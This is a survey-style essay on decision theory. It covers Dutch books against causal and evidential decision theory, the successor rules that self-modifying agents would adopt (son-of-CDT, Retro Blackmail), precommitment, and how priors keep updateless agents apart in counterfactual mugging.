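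Another repair lets the buyer use a range of probabilities and judge each option by the probability least favourable to it. If her range includes a 25% chance that box 1 is full and a 25% chance that box 2 is, each purchase has a worst-case expected value of −$0.25, so she declines both. She still takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem, because two-boxing is worth $1,000 more under every probability in her range.

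Solomon (2025), in *Risk-averse Causalists aren’t so easily frustrated*, argues that a causalist who dislikes risk can choose the safe option in a closely related case. The same might work here under Buchak's formula. If r(p) = p² and each box is 50% likely to be full, buying one is worth −$1 + 0.25 × $3 = −$0.25, so a cautious CDT agent declines. But she may change her mind, because once she expects to decline, she should think the seller probably predicted that and filled both boxes. If she is 75% confident of that and divides the rest evenly, each box is 87.5% likely to be full and worth about $1.30 to her after the $1 price, so she wants to buy one.

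Oesterheld and Conitzer call their case a "devastating counterexample" to CDT in its orthodox form. That seems fair if the claim is limited to the orthodox form, since repairing CDT with a range of probabilities would save the buyer's money without changing her answer to Newcomb's problem.

### Psycho Insurance

Arif Ahmed published an earlier trap for CDT in 2014. An agent may press a button or leave it alone. If a reliable predictor expected her to press it, pressing costs $1, and if he expected her not to, pressing earns $1. After she chooses, but before she learns the result, she may bet that the prediction was right, winning $0.50 if it was and losing $1.50 if it wasn't.

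| | Predictor expected her to press | Predictor expected her not to press |
|---|---|---|
| Press and bet | −$0.50 | −$0.50 |
| Press and don't bet | −$1.00 | $1.00 |
| Don't press, but bet | −$1.50 | $0.50 |
| Neither press nor bet | $0 | $0 |

Since the agent trusts the predictor, she will take the bet. Suppose that before choosing, she thinks he more than likely expected her to press, with a probability above 50%. Given that she is going to bet, CDT then favours pressing, and she loses $0.50 for certain. She would have lost nothing if she had neither bet nor pressed.

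Schwarz, in *A dutch book against CDT?*, replies that the agent's initial probability shouldn't decide her choice, because it will change as she deliberates. She should look for an equilibrium, a state of mind that still seems right once she is in it. There appear to be three. She expects −$0.50 if she is sure she will press, $0.50 if she is sure she won't, and $0 if she is evenly undecided. Schwarz favours a version of CDT that selects the best equilibrium. On that version, the agent leaves the button alone and takes the bet, as EDT also recommends, and she probably wins $0.50.

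Other versions of CDT permit any equilibrium, including the one in which she presses. Schwarz doubts that even these lead to the loss. An agent who is sure she will press thinks the predictor expected it. If she imagines not pressing, she may imagine still believing that he expected her to press. She would then think he had made a mistake, and she would refuse the bet. She would end up with $0, which is better than −$0.50, so pressing would not be an equilibrium.

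This defence is less useful against the Adversarial Offer, where no settled decision is stable. The buyer could be stably undecided between the two boxes, but if the seller can predict which box she will end up taking, she will still lose money on average.

### Whether causal and evidential expectations must match

Abram Demski generalised this kind of trap in *Dutch-Booking CDT* and published a revised argument in October 2020. Demski concludes that whenever an agent gives some probability to an act, the act's causal and evidential expected values should be equal. Otherwise, a bookmaker can take her money.

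Newcomb's problem illustrates the revised argument. Suppose a CDT agent thinks she is equally likely to take one box or two, and therefore that the opaque box is 50% likely to be full. For $0.40, a bookmaker offers her a ticket that applies only if she one-boxes. It pays her $1 if the box is full and costs her $1 if it is empty. Given that she one-boxes, the box is 99% likely to be full, so the ticket is worth 0.5 × ($0.99 − $0.01) = $0.49 to her, and she buys it.

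When she has to choose, the bookmaker offers to buy the ticket back for $0.20. She now evaluates her options causally, holding the probability of a full box at 50%. If she one-boxes, the ticket is worth 0.5 × $1 − 0.5 × $1 = $0, and if she two-boxes, it does not apply. She therefore sells it whichever act she prefers, and ends up $0.20 poorer. She has learned nothing since she bought the ticket, and the bookmaker never needed to know what was in the box or what she would do.

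The argument works only if the agent is uncertain what she will choose. A causalist who is sure she will two-box gives the ticket no value and won't buy it. She can still think that one-boxing has different causal and evidential values. Demski replies that real agents are rarely certain what they will do, and that a theory of rational choice should also give good advice to people who don't yet follow it. But the less likely an act is, the less the bookmaker can take. Demski also assumes that buying the ticket doesn't change what the agent is likely to do, which is plausible when the bets are small compared with the other stakes.

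If uncertain agents accepted this argument, their verdicts would converge, since CDT and EDT would assign the same value to every act they might perform. Demski doesn't treat this convergence as a victory for EDT, because a causalist could keep her theory and change her view of what would happen if she acted differently. But most causalists hold that the box would contain the same amount whatever the agent did, and they might rather lose twenty cents than give up that view. Demski was also unsure how much weight to give Dutch books.

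### Evidentialists who pay to stay ignorant

EDT is vulnerable too. In *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem* (2019), Wells sought a case in which evidentialists do worse than causalists even though neither is luckier. A fair coin determines whether a box contains a cheque for $6,000 or a bill for $4,000. The agent must take the box, either for free or for $3,000. Paying seems absurd because she gets nothing extra for the money.

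A reliable predictor has already guessed whether she will pay for the box, and has turned a light on or off. If the box contains the cheque and he expected her to take it for free, the light is on. If it contains the bill and he expected her to pay, the light is off. In the other two cases, he tossed a coin to decide. She can look at the light for free before she chooses, or pay $2,000 to choose without looking.

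Suppose for simplicity that the predictor is never wrong. If the agent sees that the light is on and then pays for the box, the box must contain the cheque. If she takes it for free, there is a one-in-three chance that it contains the bill. The expected values under EDT are:

| | Light is on | Light is off |
|---|---|---|
| Pay $3,000 for the box | $3,000 | −$3,667 |
| Take it for free | $2,667 | −$4,000 |

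An EDT agent who looks will pay for the box whatever the light shows. Before looking, she can see that paying for the box would lose her $2,000 on average, while taking it for free would gain her $1,000. She therefore pays the $2,000 fee to keep herself from looking, takes the box for free, and loses $1,000 on average. A CDT agent takes the box for free whatever the light shows, so she has no reason to pay the fee and gains $1,000 on average.

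This case closely resembles the trap with the opt-out. In both, the agent pays to prevent a choice that she can foresee making and regards as a mistake. The CDT agent pays $0.20 in the opt-out case, and the EDT agent pays $2,000 in this one. A defender of EDT could object that the EDT agent loses only because she can't bind herself in advance to taking the box for free. Wells answers that the CDT agent can't bind herself either and still does better.

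Ahmed disputes this argument in *Equal Opportunities in Newcomb's Problem and Elsewhere* (2020), arguing that Wells's example could describe four different decision problems and that evidentialists do at least as well as causalists in each. He also objects that the two agents in Wells's example begin with different evidence, since the evidentialist knows she will later follow EDT and the causalist knows she will later follow CDT. He then gives his own case, in which causalists have the same opportunities as evidentialists and end up poorer.

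Weatherson (2024), in *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?*, doubts that evidentialists can consistently make this complaint. They compare the winnings of one-boxers and two-boxers in Newcomb's problem, even though there, too, one-boxers expect a full box and two-boxers expect an empty one. Ahmed's standard would therefore also rule out the best-known argument for one-boxing.

### A game that evidentialists lose on average

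Weatherson's own example avoids the complaint. A chooser sees the result of a fair coin toss and says "Up" or "Down". A demon, who has almost certainly predicted her strategy, hears what she says and guesses how the coin landed. The chooser's payoffs, in units of utility, are:

| | Demon guesses heads | Demon guesses tails |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, and she says "Up" | 40 | 400 |
| Heads, and she says "Down" | 0 | 0 |
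| Tails, and she says "Up" | 40 | 28 |
| Tails, and she says "Down" | 0 | 44 |

On heads, everyone says "Up". On tails, if the demon predicted "Up", he expects to hear the same word however the coin lands, so he guesses at random, and "Up" is worth 34 on average. If he predicted "Down" and hears it, he knows that the coin landed tails, and the agent gets 44. Since 44 is more than 34, EDT recommends "Down". The demon can then always tell how the coin landed, and the evidentialist averages (40 + 44) / 2 = 42.

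Under Gallow's version of CDT, an agent judges each choice by how much it improves on the alternative. If the demon has predicted "Up", saying "Up" brings her 12 more than the 22 she would get from "Down". If he has predicted "Down", saying "Down" brings her only 4 more than the 40 she would get from "Up". The first improvement is larger, so she always says "Up". The demon therefore learns nothing, and he sometimes wrongly guesses tails when the payoff is 400, so she averages 127.

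Nobody in this game loses money, and Weatherson uses it to criticize ranking theories by their followers' winnings, not to refute EDT. Such a ranking can reverse because of a payoff that plays no part in the choice the theories disagree about. If the 400 were less than 60, the evidentialist would do better on average, although both agents would make the same choices as before. Some versions of CDT also agree with EDT on tails, so their followers would average 42 too.

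### Paying for better news

In *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, Isaacs and Levinstein (2024) describe a simpler trap. Captors toss a fair coin and will free their prisoner, John, if it lands heads and torture him if tails. First they show him a light on two occasions and erase his memory after each. On each occasion, the light is 90% likely to be green if the coin landed heads and 90% likely to be red if it landed tails. Whenever John sees red, he may pay $1 to rig the light so that it is red on any later occasion too. He knows that he makes the same choice every time.

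John has just seen a red light. If he is someone who doesn't pay, he would see 1.8 red lights on average if the coin landed tails and 0.2 if it landed heads, so the chance of torture is 1.8 / 2, or 90%. If he is someone who pays, the rigged lights raise these averages to 1.89 and 0.29, so the chance is 1.89 / 2.18, or about 87%. Paying is evidence of a lower chance of torture, so by EDT he should pay. But the coin has already landed, and payers are tortured exactly as often as non-payers. Paying only adds red lights, which makes each one weaker evidence of torture.

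CDT and FDT both tell John to keep his dollar. The tickle defence doesn't help the evidentialist, because the evidence comes from John's choice itself and not from a hidden cause of it. The calculation depends on how people should form beliefs when they don't know what time it is. Under one minority view, John's chances are the same whether or not he pays. Isaacs and Levinstein avoid this problem by making one light bright and the other dim, so that no two moments look alike. They also acknowledge that EDT would probably give a different answer if it required choices to be ratifiable.

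### Sleeping Beauty's bets

The best-known Dutch book against EDT also involves memory loss. In the Sleeping Beauty problem, experimenters put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her on Monday only. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday and Tuesday, and on Tuesday she doesn't remember Monday. "Halfers" think that when she wakes, she should be 50% confident that the coin landed heads. "Thirders" say one third, because if the experiment were repeated many times, only a third of her awakenings would follow heads.

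Christopher Hitchcock devised a Dutch book against halfers in 2004. On Sunday, Beauty pays 15 for a ticket worth 30 if the coin landed tails. At each awakening, she pays 10 for a ticket worth 20 if it landed heads. A halfer thinks every ticket is fairly priced, but buying them all loses her 5 whichever way the coin lands. According to *Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds* (2026), the Dutch book works only if she is a causal decision theorist. An EDT agent assumes that if she buys a ticket on one day, she will buy it on both. She would therefore lose 20 on tails and gain only 10 on heads, so she refuses.

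Conitzer (2015), in *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists*, showed that halfers can be exploited even if they adopt EDT, which had seemed to protect them. In his version of the experiment, the experimenters always wake Beauty on both days. On Monday, a coin toss determines whether her room is white or black. On Tuesday, a second toss determines whether it is grey or the opposite of Monday's colour. Before the experiment, a bookmaker offers her a bet that costs 20 and pays 42 if the second toss gives grey. Each time she wakes in a white or black room, he offers another bet that costs 24 and pays 33 if the second toss gives the opposite colour.

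| | Tuesday's room is grey | Tuesday's room is the opposite colour |
|---|---|---|
| Bet before the experiment | +22 | −20 |
| First bet on waking | −24 | +9 |
| Second bet on waking | no offer | +9 |
| Total | −2 | −2 |

The first bet is a good one by either theory. Suppose Beauty then wakes in a white room. Halfers and thirders can agree that the second toss now has a two-thirds chance of having given the opposite colour. A CDT agent expects the new bet to pay 2/3 × 33 = 22. It costs 24, so she declines. An EDT agent reasons that if she accepts in a white room, she would also accept in a black one, since the two situations are exactly alike. She would therefore win 9 twice if the second toss gave the opposite colour, and lose 24 otherwise. Her expected gain is 2/3 × 18 − 1/3 × 24 = 4, so she accepts. Counting the first bet, she is then sure to lose 2.

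An evidentialist could avoid the loss by denying that her choice in one room is evidence about her choice in the other. Conitzer finds this unreasonable, and compares it to seeing Kim treat someone on her left kindly and drawing no conclusion about how she treats people on her right. Even without memory loss, two psychological twins who share a bank account and can't communicate could take the same bets at the same time, one in a white room and one in a black room, and lose the same amount. Conitzer suggests that evidentialists might retreat to a restricted version of EDT, though it is unclear how they would state it.

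*A Dutch book for CDT thirders* (2020) presents a Dutch book against causalists who are thirders, in a generalised version of the Sleeping Beauty problem. Hitchcock's Dutch book works against causalists who are halfers, so a CDT agent can be exploited whichever view she takes.

### Several ways to stop losing

An agent who wanted only to avoid exploitation could do so in several ways that lead to different theories. A causalist worried by the Adversarial Offer could switch to EDT and start taking one box in Newcomb's problem, or she could adopt a range of probabilities and keep taking two. An evidentialist worried by John's payments could become a causalist, or she could accept only ratifiable choices and still call herself an evidentialist. Either way she would take both boxes, so she and the causalist could end up exchanging answers.

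Updateless theories are the strongest candidates for where these pressures would lead agents. An agent who uses her prior to choose a whole policy will never choose one that is certain to lose money when she could refuse every offer and lose nothing. In Conitzer's case, she accepts the first bet, refuses the others and expects to gain 0.5 × 22 − 0.5 × 20 = 1. In the opt-out version of the Adversarial Offer, she never pays the $0.20.

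Updateless versions of both CDT and EDT avoid sure losses of this kind, but they still disagree about whether to cooperate with a twin. They also require an agent to stick to her policy when she would prefer to abandon it. An agent who can do that may also be able to escape ordinary money pumps. For example, someone with circular preferences about contracts could resolve to stop trading after the second one. Gustafsson argues that this kind of resolve isn't a good answer to money pumps, and anyone who agrees will be less impressed that updateless agents avoid sure losses.

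Critics can also describe updateless agents as the ones who accept sure losses, as they do in the transparent version of Newcomb's problem and in the Bomb case. To agree on which theory avoids exploitation, agents would first have to agree on whether to count losses from the prior or from the moment of choice, and they already disagree about that in Bomb.

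## Whether agents that can rewrite themselves end with the same rule

An agent who can rewrite her own decision rule can change it without waiting for pressure from traders and bookmakers. She can consider the problems she expects to face and install whichever rule would serve her best. Brian Skyrms pointed out in 1982 that choosing a decision method is itself a decision problem, so she can use her present theory to make the choice. The rule she would install is her successor rule.

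We can model self-modification as a function f that takes an agent's decision procedure D and returns f(D), the procedure the agent would choose to use next. A procedure is a fixed point if f(D) = D, meaning an agent that uses it would choose to keep it. Agents converge only if every starting procedure leads, after one or more rewrites, to the same fixed point.

Agents that rewrite themselves could each reach a fixed point, meaning a rule they would no longer change, without all reaching the same one. Repeatedly taking the square root of any positive number gives results that approach 1. Rounding to the nearest whole number also leads to a fixed point, but which one depends on the starting number, so 2.3 becomes 2 and 6.8 becomes 7. Reflective agents would converge if rewriting worked like taking square roots, but not if it worked like rounding.

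### How easily a rule can be a fixed point

An agent that can rewrite itself has reason to keep the goals it starts with. If someone offered Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people, he would refuse it because he could foresee the killings and wouldn't want them to happen. In *Reflectively consistent degree of freedom*, Yudkowsky contrasts goals with ordinary incompetence. A machine that kept improving itself would probably come to understand relativity, since ignorance of physics is a handicap whatever its goals, but it would have no similar reason to replace those goals. Yudkowsky thinks decision theories resemble goals in this respect, because UDT and the theory that a CDT agent would adopt by rewriting itself are different, yet both seem to be fixed points, meaning that an agent using either one would see no reason to switch.

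Some fixed points are obviously bad theories. In *On choosing how to choose*, Pettigrew (2023) calls a theory self-recommending if it permits an agent to choose that theory. The theory that every option is permissible passes this test.

An agent can also leave a fixed point that merely permits her to stay. Someone who accepts any plan that is good enough would be content to remain as she is or to become someone who always looks for the best plan. In *Reflective stability*, Yudkowsky therefore calls an agent stable in some respect only if she would refuse to build a successor that differed from her in that respect.

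Failing Pettigrew's test may be more informative than passing it. Pettigrew shows that Savage's version of expected utility theory is self-recommending, but that Buchak's theory of risk and nearly all the theories for agents who use a range of probabilities are not. A causalist who adopted such a range to protect herself from the Adversarial Offer might therefore have reason to rewrite herself again. The test doesn't favour CDT or EDT, though, because Pettigrew assumes that the state of the world is independent of what the agent chooses.

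The rule an agent adopts when she rewrites herself also depends on what she expects to happen. A CDT agent who expects never to meet a predictor or a copy of herself has no reason to change her rule. A useful comparison must therefore give the agents the same expectations and confine them to fair problems, in which nobody rewards a way of reasoning for its own sake.

### The successor of CDT

A CDT agent judges a rewrite, like any other act, by what it would cause. Becoming a one-boxer before the predictor examines her would make him more likely to fill the box, but doing so afterwards would only cost her $1,000. She therefore installs a rule to take one box if the predictor examines her after the rewrite, and both boxes if he examined her before it.

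This rule is known as son-of-CDT. According to Arbital's encyclopedia entry *Son of CDT*, the moment of the rewrite has "magical significance" for an agent who follows the rule, and any agents she creates will treat the same moment as special. Son-of-CDT is therefore a fixed point under self-rewriting.

Agents who always one-box end up richer, but she makes an exception for earlier predictors because she is still a CDT agent when she writes the rule. She believes the exception will gain her $1,000 without changing what is in the box, so she would regard leaving it out as a mistake. A predictor who examined her before the rewrite can foresee this, and he leaves the box empty.

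The date is only a rough guide to what her successor will do, which depends on whether the rewrite causally affects the prediction. If a predictor makes his forecast next year from a copy of her code that he saved last year, her successor will still two-box.

So even agents who start with the same theory can end up with different rules. Suppose one CDT agent rewrites herself at seven o'clock and another at nine, and a predictor examines both at eight. The first takes one box, while the second takes two, and nothing the second learns later will lead her to change.

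Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2018), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, found the same dependence on timing in agents who can sign contracts but can't rewrite themselves. An agent can pay $300,000 to sign a contract that requires her to pay another $2,000 if she takes both boxes, which makes two-boxing $1,000 worse than one-boxing. A CDT agent signs only if the predictor has not yet made his prediction. An EDT agent never signs, because she expects to one-box anyway.

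The results are similar when an agent faces a copy of herself. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) describes a CDT agent who is about to be copied and then play a prisoner's dilemma against the copy, where each gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. Before the copying, she would rewrite herself to cooperate, because the copy would inherit the change and she would get 2 points instead of 1. If her only chance to rewrite herself comes after the copying, she leaves herself unchanged. Her twin has the same chance and will use it in the same way, but she can't cause her twin to do anything, and she would lose a point by cooperating alone.

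### Retro-blackmail

Soares and Fallenstein use a case called Retro Blackmail to show that son-of-CDT can still cost an agent money. A researcher has a copy of a wealthy artificial agent's original code. He can release a computer virus that will cost both of them $150 million unless the agent pays him $100 million. He will release it only if studying the code makes him confident that the agent will pay. The agent knows all this and can rewrite herself before he decides.

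She would do best to be an agent who installs a rule of refusing to pay, because the researcher could work this out from her original code and would leave her alone. But the code he is studying already exists, so a CDT agent thinks that nothing she does now can affect his conclusion, and that installing the rule can only hurt her. If he concludes that she will pay, he will release the virus, and a rule of refusing would cost her $150 million instead of $100 million. If he concludes that she will refuse, she is safe whether or not she installs the rule.

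Soares and Fallenstein calculate that she might even pay $49 million to avoid having the rule installed if she was sure the virus was coming. She would also refuse the rule if someone offered it before the researcher obtained her code, because he would be studying the original version anyway.

### The successor of EDT

An EDT agent judges each rewrite by what making it would indicate. In Newcomb's problem, when the predictor has already examined her, installing a one-boxing rule is good evidence that he foresaw it and filled the box, so she installs it. She also installs a rule to cooperate with a twin who split off earlier, because installing it is evidence that her twin is doing the same. In Retro Blackmail, installing a rule to refuse to pay is evidence that the researcher will find that her original code leads to refusal.

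She still has reason to rewrite herself, because she can foresee that information will change her choices for the worse. Everitt and colleagues find that she would avoid looking inside the boxes if she could, since she takes both once she has seen what they contain. If she could first install a one-boxing rule, she could look safely.

Soares and Fallenstein give a more expensive example, which has the same structure as XOR Blackmail. An agent thinks there is a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost her $150 million. A researcher who knows whether the scandal is coming, and can predict her perfectly, will ask her for $100 million if either there is no scandal and she will pay, or there is a scandal and she won't. Before any message arrives, she can compare two rules:

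| | No scandal (99.6%) | Scandal (0.4%) | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay if asked | loses $100 million | loses $150 million | $100.2 million |
| Refuse if asked | loses nothing | loses $150 million | $0.6 million |

An EDT agent who can rewrite herself at this stage adopts a rule of refusing to pay. If her first chance to rewrite herself comes after the message, she pays, because paying would then be evidence that there is no scandal. The rule she adopts therefore depends on what she has learned by the time she rewrites herself, whereas a CDT agent's depends on what she can still affect.

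### The successor of an updateless theory

An updateless agent chooses her whole policy using her prior. If she later considers rewriting herself, she compares the same policies using the same prior and gets the same answer. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski sketches similar results for several versions of updateless decision theory.

Yudkowsky and Soares similarly say that, as far as they know, FDT is stable in fair problems. They consider whether an FDT agent who receives a blackmail letter would want to follow CDT just long enough to pay. She wouldn't, because the blackmailer writes only to people who will pay, and he would have foreseen the change. The example supports their claim but doesn't prove it, and critics dispute which problems are fair.

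The next table compares the three successors. It assumes that the agents rewrite themselves before they see inside a box or receive a demand, that the predictors can foresee the rewrite, and that the updateless agent considers evidential or logical connections as well as causal ones.

| | Successor of CDT | Successor of EDT | Successor of an updateless theory | Do all three agree? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
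| Newcomb's problem, if the predictor examines the agent after the rewrite | one box | one box | one box | yes |
| Newcomb's problem, if the predictor examined her before the rewrite | two boxes | one box | one box | no |
| Prisoner's dilemma with a twin who split off before the rewrite | defect | cooperate | cooperate | no |
| Retro Blackmail | pay | refuse | refuse | no |

The successors of EDT and of the updateless theory agree in all four problems, but they would disagree if the EDT agent had learned too much before rewriting herself. For example, if she had already seen a million dollars in a transparent box, she would install a rule that takes both boxes.

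In these examples, rewriting removes much of the disagreement between the three agents, but not all of it. All three will one-box with any predictor who examines them after the rewrite. But each agent's final rule still depends on the theory she started with, and for CDT and EDT agents, it also depends on when they rewrite themselves.

### Whether son-of-CDT is an unprincipled patchwork

In his 2019 exchange with Ben Garfinkel, Rob Bensinger argued that son-of-CDT gives up everything that made CDT attractive. A causalist who adopts it no longer refuses on principle to make things worse, since she will leave $1,000 behind whenever the predictor examined her recently enough. Her new theory is something like an updateless one with an odd exception that costs her money. Bensinger saw no reason to keep the exception and thought she should just switch to UDT.

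Bensinger described a woman who adopts son-of-CDT at the age of 20 and later takes part in a vote where a group does best if its members coordinate. She will coordinate with friends if they learned to think alike about voting during the summer after her birthday, but not if they did so the summer before or by growing up with the same teachers. Bensinger considered this cutoff arbitrary, since it exists only because she started from CDT.

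Garfinkel doubted that the agent would take any of these similarities into account, because changing herself doesn't cause her friends to vote differently. Garfinkel therefore didn't see the patchwork that Bensinger described.

Garfinkel seems to be right about most of Bensinger's example. If the agent and her friends think alike because they read the same book, her rewrite has no effect on how they vote, and her successor ignores the resemblance whichever summer they read it. If her friends learned their way of thinking from her after the rewrite, the rewrite does affect how they vote, and her successor takes this into account. So the causal principle she started with explains which resemblances her successor counts. But which ones it counts still depends on when she happened to rewrite herself, and that has nothing to do with how good a rule is.

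They also disagreed about whether any of this counts against CDT. Bensinger thought it did. Garfinkel had already accepted that CDT is self-effacing, and thought a procedure's elegance was largely irrelevant to whether the criterion that recommends it is correct.

Pettigrew's argument that no correct theory can forbid its own use could help Bensinger. If a correct theory did forbid its own use, using it would be wrong, but Pettigrew asks how it could be wrong to use a theory that is always right about which options are permissible. Pettigrew sets aside the reply that a theory might be too complicated to use by considering only ideal agents, who always succeed in following it.

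A causalist can answer that Pettigrew considers only what an agent gets from the options her theory selects. Being a two-boxer also affects what a predictor puts in the box, so a theory could recommend the right choice and still leave agents who follow it worse off.

### Binding oneself to a plan

If an agent can irrevocably commit herself to a plan, she doesn't need to edit her own code to get these benefits. *Binding and Its Consequences* (Meacham 2009) discusses how this ability, called binding, would affect followers of CDT and EDT. In one of its examples, from Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne, Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces, each half as big as the one before. He offers them to Eve one at a time, faster and faster, so that he finishes within two minutes. The whole apple is worth 1 unit of utility to her. If she takes infinitely many pieces, she will be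 expelled from Eden, which is worth −10.

Taking one more piece can't turn a finite number into an infinite one, whatever Eve does about the other pieces. If she treats her choices as independent, she should accept every piece under both CDT and EDT, and she ends up with −9. If she can bind herself, she should commit under either theory to a finite number, such as the first hundred, and she gets almost the whole apple and stays in Eden.

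Binding also removes a disagreement between the theories in Arntzenius's betting case. The Yankees have a 90% chance of winning each of ten games against the Red Sox. Before each game, the agent must bet on one of the teams:

| | Her team wins | Her team loses |
|---|---|---|
| Bet on the Yankees | wins $1 | loses $2 |
| Bet on the Red Sox | wins $2 | loses $1 |

An infallible predictor tells a bettor, before each bet, whether she will win or lose it. A CDT agent ignores the prediction, backs the Yankees every time and expects to gain $7 over ten games. An EDT agent always backs the Red Sox, because a winning bet on them gains $2 instead of $1 and a losing bet loses $1 instead of $2. She expects to lose $7. If she could bind herself before hearing the predictions, she would commit to backing the Yankees, as the CDT agent does.

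Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne conclude that a theory is not at fault if it leads to disaster only for agents who can't bind themselves. Meacham points out that this would excuse EDT in the baseball case and in transparent Newcomb, but would not fully excuse CDT. If a predictor made his prediction before the agent was born, no commitment she makes can affect it. A CDT agent will therefore take both boxes and get only $1,000, however good she is at binding herself.

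Meacham denies that a theory's bad advice can be excused because the agent would have done well if she could bind herself. Giving her that power changes the problem, and doing well in one situation doesn't justify the theory's advice in another. An agent would also do better if she knew everything, but nobody thinks this allows a decision theory to give bad advice to people who don't.

Meacham suggests a rule that gives an agent the benefits of binding without the ability. She does whatever she would have bound herself to do at the start. A strategy S, which assigns an act to every decision problem she might face, has the value

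value of S = Σ P₀(w, supposing S) × U₀(w)

Here w ranges over the ways the world might be, and P₀ and U₀ are her initial probabilities and utilities. She follows the strategy with the highest value, whether or not she has considered it before. Because she uses the same P₀ and U₀ throughout her life, it no longer matters when she rewrites herself.

This doesn't produce a single rule, because she can suppose S causally or evidentially. *Smoking Lesion Steelman* similarly defines updateless CDT and updateless EDT as the policies that a CDT agent and an EDT agent would choose as soon as they came into existence. Updateless CDT is thus son-of-CDT with the earliest possible date. Its followers will still pay in Retro Blackmail, as Soares and Fallenstein note, because even an agent's first decision comes too late to affect her original code. Agents who chose policies in the same way could also disagree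 if they started with different probabilities.

### Whether the date could stop mattering

A CDT agent might reach the updateless answer without changing her rule if she changed her beliefs about where she is. As Neal argued, someone who suspects she is the predictor's simulation has a causal reason to one-box. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) investigate how generally this approach works in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*

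In one of their examples, the predictor is only 75% accurate, which they model with a coin toss. On heads, he fills the opaque box with 50% probability. On tails, he simulates the agent and fills the box only if the simulation one-boxes. An agent who reasons as thirders do in the Sleeping Beauty problem gives herself a one-in-three chance of being the simulation. If she cares about what the real agent wins, one-boxing has an expected advantage of 1/3 × $1,000,000 − 2/3 × $1,000, or about $332,667, so a CDT agent would one-box. Similarly, a CDT agent in Retro Blackmail could have a reason to install a rule of refusal, since she might be the version that the researcher is studying.

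Cooper and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the best policy by an evidential standard is among those that CDT permits for an agent with suitable beliefs of this kind. Their methods don't work if a tiny change in her policy would abruptly change how a predictor or twin behaves. They also require her to think she might be the prediction even when nobody has simulated her. Cooper and colleagues suggest that she should perhaps treat anything certain to act as she does like an exact copy of herself, but a causalist could reasonably refuse. Without such beliefs, CDT gives its usual answer. For instance, if a predictor relies on the agent's DNA at birth, CDT recommends two-boxing from any point of view after her birth.

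The date of an agent's rewrite might instead stop mattering because, as time passes, more of the people who deal with her will base their predictions on what she is like now. If only one predictor in ten thousand relied on information from before the rewrite, a son-of-CDT agent would win about $98 less per Newcomb problem, on average, than an updateless one.

That estimate assumes that predictors don't choose their methods with her in mind, but a blackmailer would. She would refuse to pay him if he studied her present code but would pay if he relied on an old copy, so he has reason to keep the old copy and avoid learning how she has changed. Soares and Fallenstein warn that anyone with access to an agent's original code could put her in a problem that began before her rewrite.

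CDT agents who rewrite themselves are also likely to keep differing from UDT agents in how they treat agents they never interact with. Suppose that many distant civilisations contain agents who reason as a CDT agent does. Her rewrite has no effect on them, so her successor never cooperates with them. A UDT agent takes account of all the logical connections between her decisions and theirs, which, according to Arbital, would allow her to bargain with agents she could never contact.

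EDT's successor falls somewhere between the two. Finnveden argues in *When does EDT seek evidence about correlations?* that it tries to benefit the agents whose choices were correlated with the original agent's at the time of the rewrite. It will look for more evidence about who those agents were, and will change whom it helps if it finds that the original agent was mistaken. But if its choices later become correlated with a new agent's, that gives it no reason to cooperate with that agent. Two EDT agents that rewrote themselves at different times could therefore go on helping different agents indefinitely.

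Garfinkel thought that followers of all these theories would agree to build machines that one-box in future Newcomb problems and twins that cooperate with each other, but was less sure that they would agree about cooperation without causal contact. As in the Evidentialist's Wager, such disagreements matter only to agents who care about what happens elsewhere. An altruist, though, might have far more at stake in them than in all the problems on which the successors agree.

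## How starting priors and values keep agents apart

If every agent came to follow the same updateless rule, they would agree on both a criterion and a procedure. They could still make opposite choices, because each would pick the policy that is best by her own prior and values, and the rule doesn't specify what these should be.

### Counterfactual mugging

The standard example comes from Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009). An honest and perfectly reliable predictor tosses a coin. If it lands tails, he asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, he gives her $10,000, but only if he predicts she would have paid on tails. She learns about this only after the coin has landed tails, and she will never meet him again.

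CDT and EDT agents keep their money, since they know the coin has landed and paying would gain them nothing. An updateless agent compares policies by her prior. If p is her prior probability of heads:

value of paying = p × $10,000 − (1 − p) × $100

Refusing is worth $0, so she pays if p is more than 1/101, or just under 1%. An agent whose prior is 0.5 values paying at $4,950 and pays. An agent whose prior is 0.005 values it at −$49.50 and refuses. Both have applied the rule correctly, and both know that the coin landed tails. Two CDT agents with these priors would both have refused, because their earlier beliefs about the coin would no longer affect their decisions.

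### Why evidence may not help

Sterkenburg and de Heide describe well-known results showing that, under certain conditions, an agent's particular prior does not matter too much in the long run. Roughly, agents who update on the same evidence will come to agree if none of them ruled out the truth at the start.

Updateless agents can use evidence too, since a policy can specify different actions for different observations. Suppose the agent with the prior of 0.005 thinks the coin is 99% likely to have tails on both sides and 1% likely to be fair. If she can examine it before the toss, the policy "pay only if the coin is fair" is worth 0.005 × $10,000 − 0.005 × $100 = $49.50. She adopts it, finds that the coin is fair, and pays, as the other agent does.

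This works because she would have had the same evidence if the coin had landed heads. But evidence doesn't help when the reward comes from a situation that the evidence rules out. A commenter on Nesov's post imagined a second being who asks for nothing and gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused the first. If q is the prior probability of meeting the second being instead of the first, paying is worth (1 − q) × $4,950 and refusing is worth q × $10,000. An updateless agent therefore pays only if q is below about 33%.

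| Prior probability of the second being | Value of paying | Value of refusing | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $4,455 | $1,000 | pay |
| 50% | $2,475 | $5,000 | refuse |

When these two agents meet the first being, both learn that they are not dealing with the second. The agent in the bottom row still refuses because of what she would have won if she had met the second being, and nothing she learns about her actual situation gives her a reason to stop refusing.

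Other commenters objected that one can just as easily imagine a third being who rewards people for paying, so these possibilities should roughly cancel out. That is a good reason not to start with a prior of 50%. But it is an argument about which prior to have, and the updateless rule doesn't supply that argument to an agent who already has the 50% prior.

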